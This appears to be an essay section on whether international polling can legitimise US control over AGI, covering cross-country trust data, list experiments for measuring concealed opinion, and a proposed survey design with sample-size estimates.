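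*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Miner, 2026) finds that people in most of the countries surveyed viewed China more favourably. The United States kept its lead in only six, including India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. Asia Times notes that nearly half the sample came from middle-income countries, where China does best, and that China's neighbours mostly still preferred the United States. A world average would hide large differences between countries. In the Philippines, 81 percent called the United States a reliable partner and 42 percent said this of China, while in Pakistan 36 percent trusted the United States and 84 percent trusted China.

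These opinions can change quickly. In 12 countries that Pew surveyed in both 2020 and 2021, median confidence in the US president rose from 17 percent under Trump to 75 percent under Joe Biden. The 2026 results may therefore reflect opinions of one unpopular president rather than of the country. A US-controlled AGI would pass from one president to the next, so if its acceptance abroad depended on who was president, it would depend on elections in which Ngozi has no vote.

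### People whom the surveys miss

Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys did not cover China, Russia, Iran or Saudi Arabia. China alone would have nearly a fifth of the people outside MacAskill's coalition, and people there have at least as much at stake as anyone else.

Adding these countries would create another problem, because people may not answer honestly where the wrong answer could get them into trouble. A list experiment can estimate how much they hide. Researchers give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their view of any single statement. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive one. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China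 and reported in 2024 that support for the party was between 50 and 70 percent, compared with more than 90 percent when they asked directly.

In a survey about AI, the same fear could lead Chinese respondents to overstate their trust in Beijing and perhaps their distrust of Washington. A poll in an American client state with an authoritarian government might instead overstate trust in Washington. People in authoritarian countries also get much of their news about AI from government-controlled media, and a list experiment cannot correct for that.

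### What opinion can prove

Legitimacy can mean either acceptance or a right to decide, and a poll can measure only acceptance. If being trusted by 79 percent of Nigerians gave the United States a right to regulate AI for them, China would have the same right, and the two could issue contradictory rules. Both would also have a better claim than Nigeria's own government, which only 46 percent trusted.

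A government can have the right to regulate AI even if few of its citizens trust it to do so well. Only 22 percent of Greeks trusted Greece to regulate AI effectively, but the Greek parliament may still pass a law on it, because Greeks elected that parliament and can replace it. Nigerians can't elect or replace Congress, however much they like the United States. A respondent who has "some trust" in a regulator has not agreed to be governed by it, and other people in her country have not authorised her to agree for them.

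Public opinion matters more in Saward's account because people's acceptance can make an unelected representative legitimate, but only if they are free to reject the claim to represent them. A Nigerian who told Pew in 2025 that she trusted the United States, then changed her mind after the June order, had no way to make anyone in Washington act on her new opinion.

Polls are more useful for testing what defenders of American control say outsiders want. Kristol and Kagan wrote in 1996 that most major powers preferred American hegemony to the alternatives. The 2025 survey gives that claim some support in the allied countries and much less in Indonesia, Mexico and Turkey. Any claim that the world would rather have the United States in charge of AI now needs qualification.

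A defender of American control could reply that people might be better off under it even if they dislike the idea, and could be mistaken about this, as most of Public First's respondents were about who was leading. That is possible, but the defender can then no longer claim that outsiders would agree. The defender has to rely on American judgement about what is good for outsiders, which is what people who object to domination complain about.

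Low trust would also make it harder for the United States to keep control without coercion. Countries that trusted it might accept the limits that MacAskill's coalition would place on the models they train, but the coalition would need more inspections, threats and sabotage to enforce those limits on countries that did not. The more it coerced people, the stronger their claim to a say would become under the all-subjected principle.

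### A question for the next survey

Almost no poll asks about AGI in the hands of one state. A useful question would have to explain the technology in plain words, mention both its promise and its danger, and name who decides. It could read as follows:

> Some companies and governments are trying to build AI that could do almost any job more cheaply than people can. It might cure diseases and make many people richer. It might also put most people out of work or, if nobody could control it, kill a very large number of people. Suppose that [the US government] had the final decision on whether to release it. Would it be acceptable or unacceptable to you for them to decide this for the whole world?

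The pollster would randomly give each respondent one of three versions. In Nigeria, the words in brackets would be "the US government", "the US government and eight allied governments, not including Nigeria's", or "an organisation in which every country has a vote". In Germany, the second version would read "including Germany's" instead. In a follow-up, the pollster could ask whether it matters more to the respondent that the decision turns out well for people in her country or that they have a part in making it.

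Comparing the first two versions in Nigeria would show whether including allies makes American control more acceptable to people who remain outside. An ordinary national sample of 1,200 would put 400 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 1,600 people in each group. If respondents found the second version no more acceptable than the first, a coalition could not claim that including allies had made it more acceptable to outsiders. If they found it much more acceptable, the follow-up would help explain why. Nigerians who cared most about results might expect Germany or Japan to restrain Washington, while those who wanted a say in the decision would still not have one.
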